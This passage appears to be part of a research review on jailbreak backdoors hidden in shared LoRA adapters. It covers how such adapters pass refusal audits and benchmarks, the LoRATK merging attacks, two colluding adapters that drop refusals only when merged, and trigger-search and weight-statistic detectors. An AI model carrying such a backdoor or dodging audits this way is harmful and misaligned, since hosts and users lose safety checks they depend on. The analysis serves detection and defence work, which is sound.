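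For comparison, Ji and colleagues trained another Llama-2-7B-Chat with the BackdoorLLM code for the date-like trigger, but with different data and a different trigger. Its backdoor was very poorly hidden. As measured with Llama Guard, the model complied with 28.8–62.7% of requests without the trigger and 34.0–72.3% with it, and on one set it complied more often without the trigger. The training replies came from conversations in which people had marked the better of two replies. The better reply is often just the less harmful one and need not be a refusal, so the training data may have contained few refusals. If so, the failure fits the earlier argument that a backdoor cannot stay hidden unless its training data include refusals.

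### An audit with 100 requests

Suppose a host sends the base model 100 harmful requests, gets one reply to each, then loads a stranger's adapter and repeats the test. Suppose also that the averages from BackdoorLLM are the true rates.

For Llama-2-13B, the host should expect about 10 compliant replies in both tests. The standard error of the difference is

√((0.105 × 0.895 + 0.103 × 0.897)/100) ≈ 0.043

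or about 4 replies, while the expected difference is a fifth of a reply. The host would need around 200,000 requests per test before a gap that small amounted to two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Even then, the backdoored model would be the one that looked slightly safer.

For Llama-2-7B, the host should expect 21 compliant replies from the base model and 34 with the adapter. The standard error is now about 6 replies, so the gap is roughly two standard errors. If the host flags an adapter only when the gap is at least two standard errors, it has about an even chance of catching this one. With 400 requests, the standard error as a share of requests halves, so the same percentage gap is about four standard errors, and the host would hardly ever miss it. Giving both versions the same requests usually makes the comparison more precise.

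The host has even less reason to suspect the adapter with the other two models. With Llama-3-8B, the expected gap is two replies. With Mistral it is 27, more than four standard errors, but this gap makes the adapter look safer.

So a larger test can determine whether an adapter has weakened the model's refusals, but not why, and one common cause is innocent.

### Refusals lost by accident

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested how ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning affects refusals. The researchers wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 score each reply for harm from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

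They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat once through each of three popular harmless datasets. The harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly, both collections of general instructions and answers. It rose from 0% to 18.8% after LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to larger increases.

The rises are therefore between 11.5 and 18.8 points. The backdoors in BackdoorLLM raised the rate without the trigger by 13 points in the same base model, which is within that range. The match is only approximate, because the two studies used different scorers and Qi and colleagues trained all the weights in these experiments. But if a host finds a 13-point rise, an adapter with no backdoor could easily have caused it.

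More recent studies have found the same kind of loss with adapters. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) removed every safety-related question from Alpaca and Dolly, then used the remaining data to train adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds (the starting values for the random choices in training) and tested the resulting models on 440 harmful requests. Compliance with these requests rose substantially in every case.

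Fraser and colleagues call those models instruction-tuned, but the files they link to have the names that Meta and Mistral use for versions without chat training. If they used those versions, part of the rise may come from the models learning to follow instructions at all. *RefusalGuard* (2026) avoids this problem for at least one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adapters trained on school-level maths problems substantially weakened refusals in both Llama and the smaller Gemma-2-2B, though less than adapters trained on harmful data did.

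Harmless training reduces refusal by widely varying amounts, so a host can't subtract a standard loss and treat anything beyond it as suspicious. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, the same data and settings gave a compliance rate of 73% or 82% depending only on the random seed. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions instead of the original answers, it lost far less of its refusal behaviour, and on Dolly it became slightly safer for a while. They conclude that the loss comes from the new material rather than the mechanics of adapter training.

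Ordinary adapter training on harmless data can also increase refusals. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), it raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model from 82% to 95%. An unexpected increase like the backdoored Mistral's therefore doesn't prove there is a backdoor either.

Some adapters with no hidden trigger are likely to weaken refusals more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers selected harmless training examples that the model represented internally much like harmful ones, and found that training on them weakened refusals. Its own experiments use harmless answers to harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, and examine when training on these also makes the model answer harmful requests. Someone making an adapter for nurses or security engineers might well train on many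 such examples, because a chat model that refuses ordinary questions about overdoses or malware is of little use to those users.

### A backdoored model in a safety audit

Qi and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor could get through a safety audit. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful requests that contained a three-word trigger and were paired with harmful answers, and on an equal number without the trigger that were paired with refusals. They then tested the model on their 330 requests.

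The backdoored model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the trigger and 63.3% with it. The original model's rate was 1.8%. The 4.2% and 1.8% rates correspond to 14 and 6 harmful replies out of 330, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors.

Qi and colleagues gave the same 330 requests to several other versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had no backdoor, so the backdoored model can be compared with them.

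| Version of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate without a trigger |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8% to 5.5%, depending on the system prompt |
| Backdoored | 4.2% |
| Trained on Dolly | 23.9% |
| Trained on Alpaca | 31.8% |
| Trained on openly harmful examples | 91.8% |

The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, differed between the experiments, so small differences in the table mean little, but the large ones are clear. An auditor who rejected every model above 10% would reject the openly harmful version and both harmless ones but accept the backdoored one.

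The likely reason is that the attacker's training data contained refusals and the harmless datasets did not. An honest adapter maker who doesn't think to include refusals will therefore often produce a model that looks less safe than an attacker's. Qi and colleagues also tried mixing safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) into the Alpaca data, which lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to about 20–22%, still well above the original model's 5.5%.

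With the trigger, 63.3% of replies received the highest harm score, compared with 91.8% after openly harmful training. Both figures leave out replies that gave somewhat less help with harmful requests.

This was a single experiment on a closed model from 2023, and OpenAI did not disclose how its service changed the weights, so it may not have involved an adapter. Whichever model is tested, the audit contains no prompts with the trigger. A tester could try to find the trigger by adding phrases to the requests, but there are far too many possible phrases to try them all.

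### Capability benchmarks

Hosts also commonly run capability benchmarks to check whether a new adapter has damaged the model's general abilities. A clumsy backdoor might cause a sharp drop, which is a good reason to reject an adapter in any case. But hosts learn very little about the model's refusals from these benchmarks, because they consist of questions the model would never refuse.

Lermen and colleagues made an openly uncensored adapter that removed nearly all of the model's refusals without lowering its scores on general tests. A capability benchmark that cannot detect this loss also cannot detect one that occurs only when a certain phrase is present.

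Capability scores do help in interpreting a low harm score, which may reflect incompetence instead of refusal. Qi and colleagues suggest that incompetence is why longer training on Alpaca did not keep raising the harmfulness rate. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for tying measurements of safety to measurements of ability. A host who does this can tell a cautious model from an incompetent one, but a well-made backdoored model is competent and, without its trigger, cautious.

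Ji and colleagues tested their backdoored models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The backdoor lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 74.1% to 73.6% and Llama-2-7B's from 47.2% to 47.1%. With the trigger present, Qwen still scored 73.6% and Llama-2 scored 46.3%, so even a tester who had guessed the trigger phrase would have seen almost no change in the scores.

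## Experiments with adapters made to be shared

The backdoored adapters in BackdoorLLM had no other use, so nobody looking for help with maths or medicine would have a reason to download one. An adapter meant to spread among strangers also needs a skill that people want. The backdoor then has to work alongside that skill, and perhaps after a user merges the adapter with another or loads it into a slightly different base model.

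Merging combines the weights of two or more adapters without further training. In its simplest form it adds the corrections together, so that a layer's matrix becomes

W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂

where ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the products AB of the two adapters. People merge adapters for ordinary reasons, for example to get a model that is better at both coding and maths.

The LoRATK study covers more of this topic than any other. It has two versions with different experiments, and only the later one includes jailbreaking.

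### The 2024 version

In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a maths adapter and a coding adapter for Llama-2-7B, the version without chat training, and tried two backdoors in each. One made the model answer questions about Joe Biden negatively, and the other made it bring up Amazon when asked about OpenAI. The researchers then loaded the adapters, unchanged, into Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They used GPT-3.5 to rate how positive the answers about Biden were, from 0 to 100.

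| Adapter | Loaded into | Positivity, clean adapter | Positivity, backdoored | Replies with "Amazon", backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Llama-2 | 76.21 | 31.79 | 92.5% |
| Maths | Llama-2-chat | 75.00 | 53.84 | 60% |
| Coding | Llama-2 | 73.08 | 29.74 | 85% |
| Coding | Llama-2-chat | 72.51 | 58.71 | 15% |

With the clean adapters, no reply from either model mentioned Amazon. The backdoors also made the adapters only slightly less useful. On maths questions, Llama-2 scored 27.67% alone, 30.22% with the clean maths adapter, and 29.28% or 29.85% with a backdoored one.

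Neither backdoor removes refusals, so these experiments can't show whether a jailbreak backdoor would have carried over to Llama-2-chat. The brand backdoor didn't conflict with the model's safety training, because a chat model has no reason to refuse to mention Amazon. The sentiment backdoor comes slightly closer to testing alignment, since chat training may discourage one-sided attacks on a politician, and its effect did shrink by half or more.

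### Moving an adapter to another base model

Liu and colleagues describe the coding backdoor as effective on the chat model too, though an insertion rate of 15% is low for that description. All their insertion rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of 40 questions, so 15% may mean six replies. Even with 40 questions, the gap between 15% and 60% is too large to be due to chance.

The coding adapter's skill also failed to carry over. Llama-2-chat solved 13.8% of a set of programming problems without an adapter and 12.4% with the clean coding adapter, whereas the maths adapter improved its maths. Two adapters are weak evidence, but the result suggests that the skill and the backdoor both depend on how well the correction AB fits the new model's weights.

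The fit matters because a different base model may represent the trigger phrase along a partly different direction. In the invented layer from earlier, the adapter recognised the phrase by its direction t and subtracted 4 from a refusal score of 5, which took the score below the threshold of 2. If t·x drops from 1 to 0.65 in another model, the adapter subtracts only 2.6, the score ends at 2.4, and the model refuses. A milder request with a starting score of 4 would end at 1.4, and the model would comply. So a jailbreak backdoor that carried over incompletely might fail on blunt requests and still work on milder ones, although neither version of the study tests this.

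### Jailbreaking in the 2025 version

For the version published in 2025, Liu and colleagues took three backdoor goals (jailbreaking, insulting the user, and refusing ordinary requests) from BackdoorLLM, along with its triggers and jailbreak data. They used newer chat models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) and adapters for commonsense reasoning, medical exam questions and programming.

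The experiments used several methods to make the backdoored adapters. In mixed training, the adapter learns a useful skill and the backdoor together. In merging, the attacker trains an adapter that contains only the backdoor and combines it with someone else's useful adapter. Merging takes much less compute at scale, because the attacker can combine a single backdoor adapter with any number of useful ones.

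Separate figures for jailbreaking exist only for Llama-3.1-8B with the commonsense adapters. These adapters differ in which matrices they change. An attention layer has four matrices (query, key, value and output). Feed-forward layers sit between the attention layers and process each token's list of numbers separately. In the table, the task score is the average accuracy on eight sets of commonsense questions, and the jailbreak rate is the attack success rate with the trigger. The merged columns give the range over five merging methods.

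| Matrices adapted | Clean: task score | Mixed training: task score | Mixed training: jailbreak rate | Merged: task score | Merged: jailbreak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, value | 87.55 | 87.61 | 100% | 85.94–87.06 | 97.98–100% |
| Query, key | 86.71 | 87.00 | 100% | 83.38–85.57 | 94.95–100% |
| Query, key, value | 87.37 | 87.40 | 100% | 86.17–87.07 | 95.96–100% |
| All four attention matrices | 88.23 | 87.85 | 98.99% | 82.09–87.74 | 95.96–100% |
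| All four, plus feed-forward | 87.79 | 87.44 | 97.98% | 86.75–87.73 | 98.99–100% |

Without any adapter, the model scored 70.38 on the same questions. A user of one of these backdoored adapters would therefore see a gain of 12 to 17 points, nearly as much as from a clean one.

Results for Mistral and Qwen appear only as averages over the three backdoor goals. The next table gives those averages for the merging method that Liu and colleagues recommend, with all the triggers present at once.

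| Model | Skill | Clean: task score | Merged: task score | Average backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Commonsense | 87.53 | 86.48 | 98.36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medicine | 65.03 | 62.55 | 99.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Programming | 43.7 | 40.91 | 99.60% |
| Mistral-7B | Commonsense | 86.18 | 85.65 | 72.63% |
| Mistral-7B | Medicine | 60.00 | 57.45 | 99.36% |
| Mistral-7B | Programming | 34.3 | 26.33 | 99.43% |
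| Qwen2.5-14B | Medicine | 71.49 | 71.03 | 97.91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Programming | 56.16 | 55.12 | 98.65% |

These averages are a poor guide to jailbreaking because they also include the other two goals. With the most basic merging method, for instance, the average success rate on Llama's commonsense adapters was only 55.33%, but the jailbreak rate was 100% for all five kinds of adapter.

### The missing comparison

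The jailbreak rates are almost perfect, but they come from phrase counting, and Liu and colleagues ran each experiment only once because there were so many combinations to cover. The rates are consistent with a test set of 99 requests, so differences between 98% and 100% would mean only one or two replies. Repeat runs might vary by more than that, since Fraser and colleagues saw larger differences from changing only the random seed.

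A more serious gap is that the study reports no jailbreak rate without the trigger, and none for the clean adapters or the untouched models. A jailbreak backdoor is defined by the rates both with and without the trigger, and an openly uncensored adapter would have scored just as well on the one rate the study gives.

Task scores can't fill that gap for the jailbreak goal, although they come close for the other two goals. When the researchers took a finished query-value adapter and trained it further to insult people, its commonsense score fell from 87.55 to 9.33, with zero on six of the eight question sets. Guessing would have scored higher, so the model had probably stopped answering the questions, and insults may have leaked into prompts that had no trigger. A jailbreak backdoor that leaked in this way would not lower the score, because commonsense questions contain nothing to refuse. The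 same further training with the jailbreak goal left the score at 86.16, which would be expected whether or not the backdoor stayed hidden.

There is also reason to doubt that the trigger alone explains the jailbreaks on Llama, because merging nearly erased two other backdoors but apparently left the jailbreak backdoor intact. With the basic merging method and query-key adapters, the insult backdoor and the backdoor for refusing ordinary requests each worked 1% of the time, while the jailbreak rate was 100%. With another method and adapters that changed every kind of matrix, the three rates were 1.5%, 3% and 98.99%.

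Jailbreaking may survive merging better. The model can already comply with harmful requests, so even a weakened trigger could reduce its tendency to refuse enough for it to do so. Alternatively, the clean commonsense adapter may have already removed most of the refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens them, and a model with an adapter trained on multiple-choice questions might answer a harmful request with something like "the correct answer is", which counts as a successful jailbreak because it contains no refusal phrase. Running the same 99 requests through the clean adapter would have shown which explanation was right.

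The same doubt applies to the Mistral results. Several of the merged commonsense adapters average exactly 33.33% across the three goals, as they would if one goal scored 100% and the other two scored zero. The goal at 100% is most likely jailbreaking, because the Mistral-7B chat model in BackdoorLLM rarely refused even before its backdoor training.

The Qwen results are more convincing evidence that the attack is real, because one merging method failed. For most of the adapters merged that way, the average success over the three goals was between 0.17% and 1.51%. Even if all those successes were jailbreaks, the jailbreak rate with the trigger in the prompt was at most 3 × 1.51%, or about 4.5%. So neither the triggers alone nor the medical and programming adapters stopped Qwen from refusing. With the recommended method, the lowest average was 97.31%, so the jailbreak rate was at least 3 ×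 97.31% − 200%, or about 92%, even if the other two goals succeeded every time.

A rise from under 5% to over 90% is too large for phrase-counting errors to explain, so on Qwen the merged backdoor adapters did change how the model answers harmful requests. But the high rates were measured only on prompts with the trigger, so they don't show whether the model with the same adapters would have refused without it.

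### Merging and the feed-forward layers

In the 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues also merged a backdoored adapter with a clean one, as an unsuspecting user might. Merging weakened all four backdoors but eliminated none of them. When the maths adapter had the backdoor and the coding adapter was clean, the merged adapter inserted Amazon in 80% of replies, down from 92.5% for the maths adapter alone. With the backdoor in the coding adapter, the rate fell from 85% to 55%. With the sentiment backdoors, answers about Biden were still clearly less positive than with two clean adapters (45.38 and 60, compared with 78.33).

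A backdoor can survive merging if the useful adapter does not change the directions that the backdoor uses. In the invented layer, a second correction that changes only the "everything else" part of the output would not affect the subtraction from the refusal score. Real adapters overlap to some extent, which would account for the dilution.

The researchers deleted one part of the maths adapter at a time to find out where the backdoor sits. Deleting the feed-forward part cut the insertion rate from 92.5% to 35% without lowering the adapter's maths score. Deleting any single attention matrix left the insertion rate between 75% and 95%.

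The results for the sentiment backdoor are less clear-cut. Deleting the feed-forward part raised positivity from 31.79 to 68.72, close to the clean adapter's 76.21. But deleting the value part raised it to 63.33, and deleting the output part raised it to 58.71. Each deletion undid more than half of the backdoor's effect, so the parts must have depended on each other.

In the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues got a clearer result for the insult backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B by testing every combination of deletions. The backdoor worked 100% of the time when the feed-forward part remained and 0% of the time when it was deleted. They did not repeat this test with a jailbreak backdoor. Backdoors confined to the feed-forward layers also mostly failed on Qwen, so the location probably varies between models. It is fair to say that insult and brand-name backdoors are mostly in the feed-forward layers of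 two Llama models, but this is still a guess for jailbreak backdoors.

### Traces that a host might notice

Liu and colleagues also looked for side effects that could give a merged adapter away. One candidate is perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th of n tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B with commonsense adapters, perplexity averaged 7.88 with the clean adapters and 8.16 with the backdoored ones, a rise of 3.6%. In terms of probability, the typical token went from 12.7% to 12.3%.

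A gap this small is of little use for filtering. A filter would have to classify each reply separately, and any cut-off between the two averages would also flag many harmless replies. A host would also need the clean version of the same adapter for comparison, and if it had that, it could use it instead of the backdoored one.

Another possible trace is a backdoor that activates when only part of the trigger is present. The researchers call how often this happens the false trigger rate, and found rates of 4.2% for insults and 3.6% for refusing ordinary requests. They give no rate for jailbreaking, which would have hinted at how the model behaves without the full trigger. Later attacks may be harder to notice this way. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, 2025) reports false trigger rates 50–70% below those of earlier methods across six adapted models.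 A cut of that size would lower 4.2% to between 1.3% and 2.1%.

Merging can also serve as a defence. Liu and colleagues merged a "safety" adapter, which other researchers had designed to reduce toxic output, into backdoored adapters for Llama-3.1-8B. Average backdoor success fell from 99.57% to 90.55% for the medical adapters and from 99.60% to 98.46% for the programming ones. Most of that reduction came from the insult backdoor, and the effect on jailbreaking was much weaker. They attribute this to the safety adapter countering visibly toxic output, which leaves it little to counter when the bad behaviour is hidden.

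A defensive adapter did somewhat better in the 2024 version, but the defenders had the great advantage of knowing the trigger, and they trained the adapter on harmless examples that contained it. Merging it in lowered the brand insertion rate from 92.5% to 75% and raised positivity about Biden from 31.79 to 47.95. Doubling the number of training examples weakened the backdoors further but did not remove them. A host that knew the trigger could also simply test for it.

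### Usefulness and attack in conflict

A skill and a backdoor can interfere with each other during training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the clean programming adapters solved 43.7% of the test problems. The average over the three backdoor goals was 16.88% with mixed training and 10.55% with further training of a finished adapter. The second result is a loss of about three quarters of the skill, which makes such an adapter unlikely to be widely used.

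Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakLoRA*, a paper for the ICLR conference in April 2026, take this conflict as their starting point. Part of the problem is that the examples push the weights in incompatible directions. If g₁ is the gradient for the skill and g₂ the gradient for the backdoor, a small training step of size η along −g₁ changes the backdoor's loss by about

−η g₁·g₂

When the dot product of the two gradients is negative, a training step that improves the skill raises the backdoor's loss, and vice versa. Wei and colleagues adjust the weight of each goal during training, which reduces these conflicts. Their backdoor also makes the model open its reply with words of agreement when the trigger is present, similar to the one-word "Sure" backdoor of Tan and colleagues.

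Wei and colleagues claim a 16.0% higher attack success rate than the best earlier attacks with adapters, and an average improvement of 16.5% on the useful tasks. Whether the 16.0% is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points, the earlier attacks can't have succeeded more than about 86% of the time in this comparison, because a 16% relative gain on 86.2% already reaches 100%. The jailbreak rates in LoRATK were between 95% and 100%, so Wei and colleagues must have compared against other attacks or used a harder test, perhaps with different models, tasks or scoring.

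The two headline gains also don't measure concealment. A model that no longer refused any prompt could still have a high success rate with the trigger and good task scores. The paper does show that the trade-off seen in LoRATK comes at least partly from the training method, so a host shouldn't expect a backdoored adapter to perform its intended task poorly.

### Two adapters that refuse alone

All the backdoors so far depend on something in the prompt. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, March 2026) instead uses two adapters and no trigger phrase. The model still refuses harmful requests when only one adapter is loaded, but complies with them, even when they are plainly worded, once a user merges the two.

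The adapters also had real skills, one for writing in the style of Shakespeare and one for maths. Ding tested them on three small chat models with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests separate from those used in training, and used a classifier made for HarmBench to label each reply as harmful or not.

| Base model | No adapter | Style adapter | Maths adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
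| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |

In five of the six cases, a single adapter made the model comply less often than with no adapter. A host that tested the two adapters separately would have found nothing wrong with either, and might have preferred them to a benign one.

The size of the effect depends on the scorer. Llama Guard 3 flagged 90.4–95.3% of the replies from the merged models, but it also flagged 25.0–31.5% of those from the unmodified models. On requests from AdvBench, the collection that supplied the training examples, neither scorer flagged any replies when only one adapter was loaded. With both loaded, Llama Guard flagged 98.2–100% and the HarmBench classifier flagged 80.4–91.1%. The AdvBench percentages are consistent with a test of 56 requests, and finding no harmful replies in a sample that small is compatible with a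 true rate of up to about 5%. The conclusion holds with either collection and either scorer, and unlike LoRATK, the paper includes the baselines needed to support it.

Other checks would have missed the attack too. Llama-3-8B scored 67.76% on MMLU without adapters and 67.40% with both. The merged models hardly ever refused harmless requests, so nothing would have seemed odd in everyday use.

Merging adapters can itself weaken refusals, so Ding also combined each malicious adapter with an unrelated, clean coding adapter on Llama-3-8B. The coding adapter alone had a harmful compliance rate of 16.0%, compared with 0.9% and 1.6% for the two malicious adapters. Adding the style adapter barely changed the coding adapter's rate, to 16.4%, and adding the maths adapter lowered it to 4.3%. The loss of refusals therefore seems specific to the intended pair, although this test used only one clean adapter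 and users might merge many others.

The two adapters' corrections evidently interact through the network's non-linear steps rather than simply adding up. If each adapter lowered the refusal score part of the way to the threshold, as each phrase does in a two-phrase trigger, a single adapter should also weaken refusals of milder requests. In most of the measurements, single adapters strengthened them instead. Ding also scaled the two corrections up and down and measured how the losses changed. Harmful answers became more likely fairly gradually as the model moved from the base weights towards the pair, but refusals stayed about as likely as in the base model with either adapter alone and dropped only when both were present.

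The attack also works with more than two adapters. On Llama-3-8B, the harmful compliance rate was 65.4% with a set of three and 65.1% with a set of four, while the average for individual adapters fell to 0.6% and 0.5%. A single adapter trained openly for harm reached 52.5%. Larger sets are less of a practical threat because a user would have to load every adapter. Even a pair has to reach the same user, so an attacker might present the adapters as companion tools and recommend using them together.

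A site that hosts adapters cannot practically screen every combination. The 783 LoRA adapters that LoRATK counted for Llama-3-8B-Instruct already make 306,153 pairs and nearly 80 million sets of three. Someone who plans to merge two particular adapters needs to test only one new combination.

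## Searching for an unknown trigger by running the model

A host that suspects a hidden trigger can add candidate phrases to a harmful request and see whether the model stops refusing. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases. At a thousand phrases a second, trying all of them on one request would take about 67,000 years. Trying every two-token phrase would take about six months, and every one-token phrase about two minutes.

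To find a trigger longer than a word or two, the host therefore needs some hint about where to look. One hint comes from near misses, phrases that resemble the trigger and also work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also drew harmful replies from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Near misses can greatly shrink the search. If any phrase containing one particular token activates the backdoor, a tester trying tokens one at a time will find that token within 128,256 attempts, however long the original trigger was.

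The host can also use the weights to compute gradients for the prompt, which estimate how swapping each token would change the probability of a refusal. The search can then try the most promising swaps first. In the invented layer from earlier, the refusal score was 5 − 4(t·x), which falls along t even when the phrase is absent, so a gradient would point straight at the trigger. But a real network has non-linear steps, so the slope may be almost flat until most of the phrase is in place. Gradient search also finds strings that jailbreak models with no backdoor. Zou and colleagues designed GCG, a widely used method, for this purpose in 2023.

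A search may find phrases that remove refusals even without the adapter. The host of an adapter can partly correct for this by also testing each phrase on the base model. A phrase that removes refusals only when the adapter is loaded is much better evidence of a backdoor than one that also works on the base model alone. Models also sometimes memorise their training examples, so a trigger might appear in text that the model generates unprompted.

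### How far a backdoor reaches beyond its trigger

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026 preprint) measured near misses in adapters. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small chat model, into a classifier that labels prompts as benign or as injections (text that tries to make a model ignore its instructions). The backdoor made the classifier label an injection as benign whenever the trigger came before it, so the implanted behaviour was a misclassification rather than a jailbreak. The trigger cited a section of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards.

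With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the adapter mislabelled all 60 test injections that had the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary test prompts was 95.7%, the same as for an adapter trained without poison. The 100% attack success rate comes from a single training run, but three runs with 24 poisoned examples averaged 93.9%. With 15 poisoned examples the average was only 31.1%, so the backdoor became reliable over a narrow range. At rank 8 instead of 16, the same 25 examples gave a success rate of 52.8%, which fits Liang and colleagues' finding that low-rank adapters are harder to backdoor.

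Lelle then tried 42 phrases in place of the trigger, and repeated the test on adapters for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct trained on the same data. The table shows how often each kind of phrase worked after training with 25 poisoned examples. The Llama column covers the two runs in which training properly installed the backdoor. It leaves out a third, in which the exact trigger worked only about 30% of the time.

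| Phrase before the injection | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 90–97% |
| The trigger with other capitals, spacing or punctuation | 98% | 69–74% |
| A different RFC and section | 92% | 21–26% |
| An RFC without a section | 81% | 22–27% |
| Another technical standard with a section | 20% | 43–48% |
| Another technical standard without a section | 16% | 54–59% |
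| A legal citation | 3% | 45–48% |
| Random rare words | 3% | 19–22% |

Qwen had learned to react to "RFC". With 50 poisoned examples, its rates for new RFC references rose to 96% when they cited a section and 90% when they didn't, so almost any RFC reference worked. From the same examples, Llama had learned to react to the trigger's first token, the lower-case "per". Phrases that began with that token worked 84–90% of the time, compared with 6–10% for all the others. Even a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" worked 85–90% of the time, because Llama's tokeniser splits that word into tokens starting with "per".

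A second trigger, a longer sentence of common words claiming an administrator's authorisation, did not spread in this way. On Qwen it worked 66.7–90% of the time over three runs. In one of those runs, replacing a single word lowered the rate only from 82% to 78%, but writing the sentence in capitals lowered it to 42%. Other kinds of phrase, including other claims of authority, worked at most 3% of the time. Lelle suggests that the triggers behaved differently because only the first contained a rare token that the model could learn to respond to. That is plausible, but it rests on two triggers, and it doesn't explain why Llama responded to a common token instead of the rare one.

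So a tester can't assume that a near miss exists, or predict from the wording of a trigger which near misses will work.

### Probing with a fixed list of phrases

Lelle also built a detector out of near misses. It requires the adapter, the base model and some test injections, but no training data. The detector puts each phrase on a list before each injection and records the share r that the adapter labels benign. Two numbers summarise the results for the whole list:

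gap = highest r − average r

mean = average r

A large gap means that one phrase works far better than the rest, while a high mean suggests that many phrases work. Lelle calibrated both measures on four clean and 30 backdoored adapters, setting each threshold at the highest value among the clean adapters.

| List of phrases | Caught by the gap | Caught by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
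| Without the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Without any RFC reference | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The missed adapters were trained on only 15 to 19 poisoned examples, so their backdoors were fairly unreliable. The same thresholds correctly classified seven adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B and four for Llama 3.2 1B, although only one adapter in each group was clean.

The false-alarm rate is much less certain. The four clean adapters set the threshold, so they could not have raised an alarm. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than all four. In the second-trigger experiment, a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031 on a longer list, above the threshold of 0.025 from the original list. With 60 injections, two wrong labels after one phrase are enough to produce a gap that size.

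The gap also failed on the second trigger when the list contained nothing close to it. The three backdoored adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and the clean one scored 0.029. The mean did slightly better. It flagged two of the three backdoored adapters, and the third was right at the threshold.

Besides the fixed list, Lelle briefly tried a search that started from 64 random six-token phrases and improved them by swapping tokens. Its scores ranked all three backdoored adapters above all three clean ones. Random scores would produce this ranking one time in 20, so the result is encouraging but weak.

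This study does not report testing either method on jailbreak backdoors. A host could adapt the list by putting the phrases before harmful requests and counting how often the model complies. It would need a much higher threshold, because many clean chat adapters comply with some harmful requests, whereas the clean classifiers almost never made the relevant mistake. Suppose a clean adapter complies with 20% of 60 requests on average, whatever phrase comes first. If the replies vary independently, each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, and the highest of 21 rates will exceed the average by about 10 points by chance. A threshold of 2.5 points would therefore flag almost every such adapter.

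### A weight statistic that failed on a larger model

Lelle proposed a second detector that needs no phrases and doesn't run the model. For each matrix that the adapter changes, it computes the typical size of an entry in the correction AB:

s = ‖AB‖ / √(dk)

Here ‖AB‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of AB, which has d rows and k columns. The statistic is the standard deviation of s over all 196 adapted matrices, so it is high when an adapter changes some matrices much more than others.

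| Base model | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.578–0.632 | 0.573–0.642 | 64.5% |

(The values are in units of 10⁻⁴. The last column gives the probability that a random backdoored adapter scores higher than a random clean one, where guessing would give 50%.)

On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the statistic perfectly separated the 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones. On the 7-billion-parameter model, 11 of the 19 backdoored adapters scored below the highest-scoring clean one. The best of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried on the larger model ranked 69.7% of pairs correctly and flagged nine of the 19 backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one.

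On the larger model, the random seed affected scores more than the backdoor did. All adapters trained with one seed scored between 0.573 and 0.600, and all those trained with another scored between 0.623 and 0.642, whether or not they were poisoned. The backdoor raised the average score by only about a quarter of the clean adapters' standard deviation, compared with about four standard deviations on the smaller model. The test is slightly unfair because some of the 19 adapters had very few poisoned examples and hardly any backdoor. But the scores of adapters with 15 poisoned examples, whose backdoors worked 96% of the time, also overlapped with those of clean adapters.

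The larger model was easier to backdoor. Five poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 25.6% over three runs on the larger model and 0% in a single run on the smaller one.

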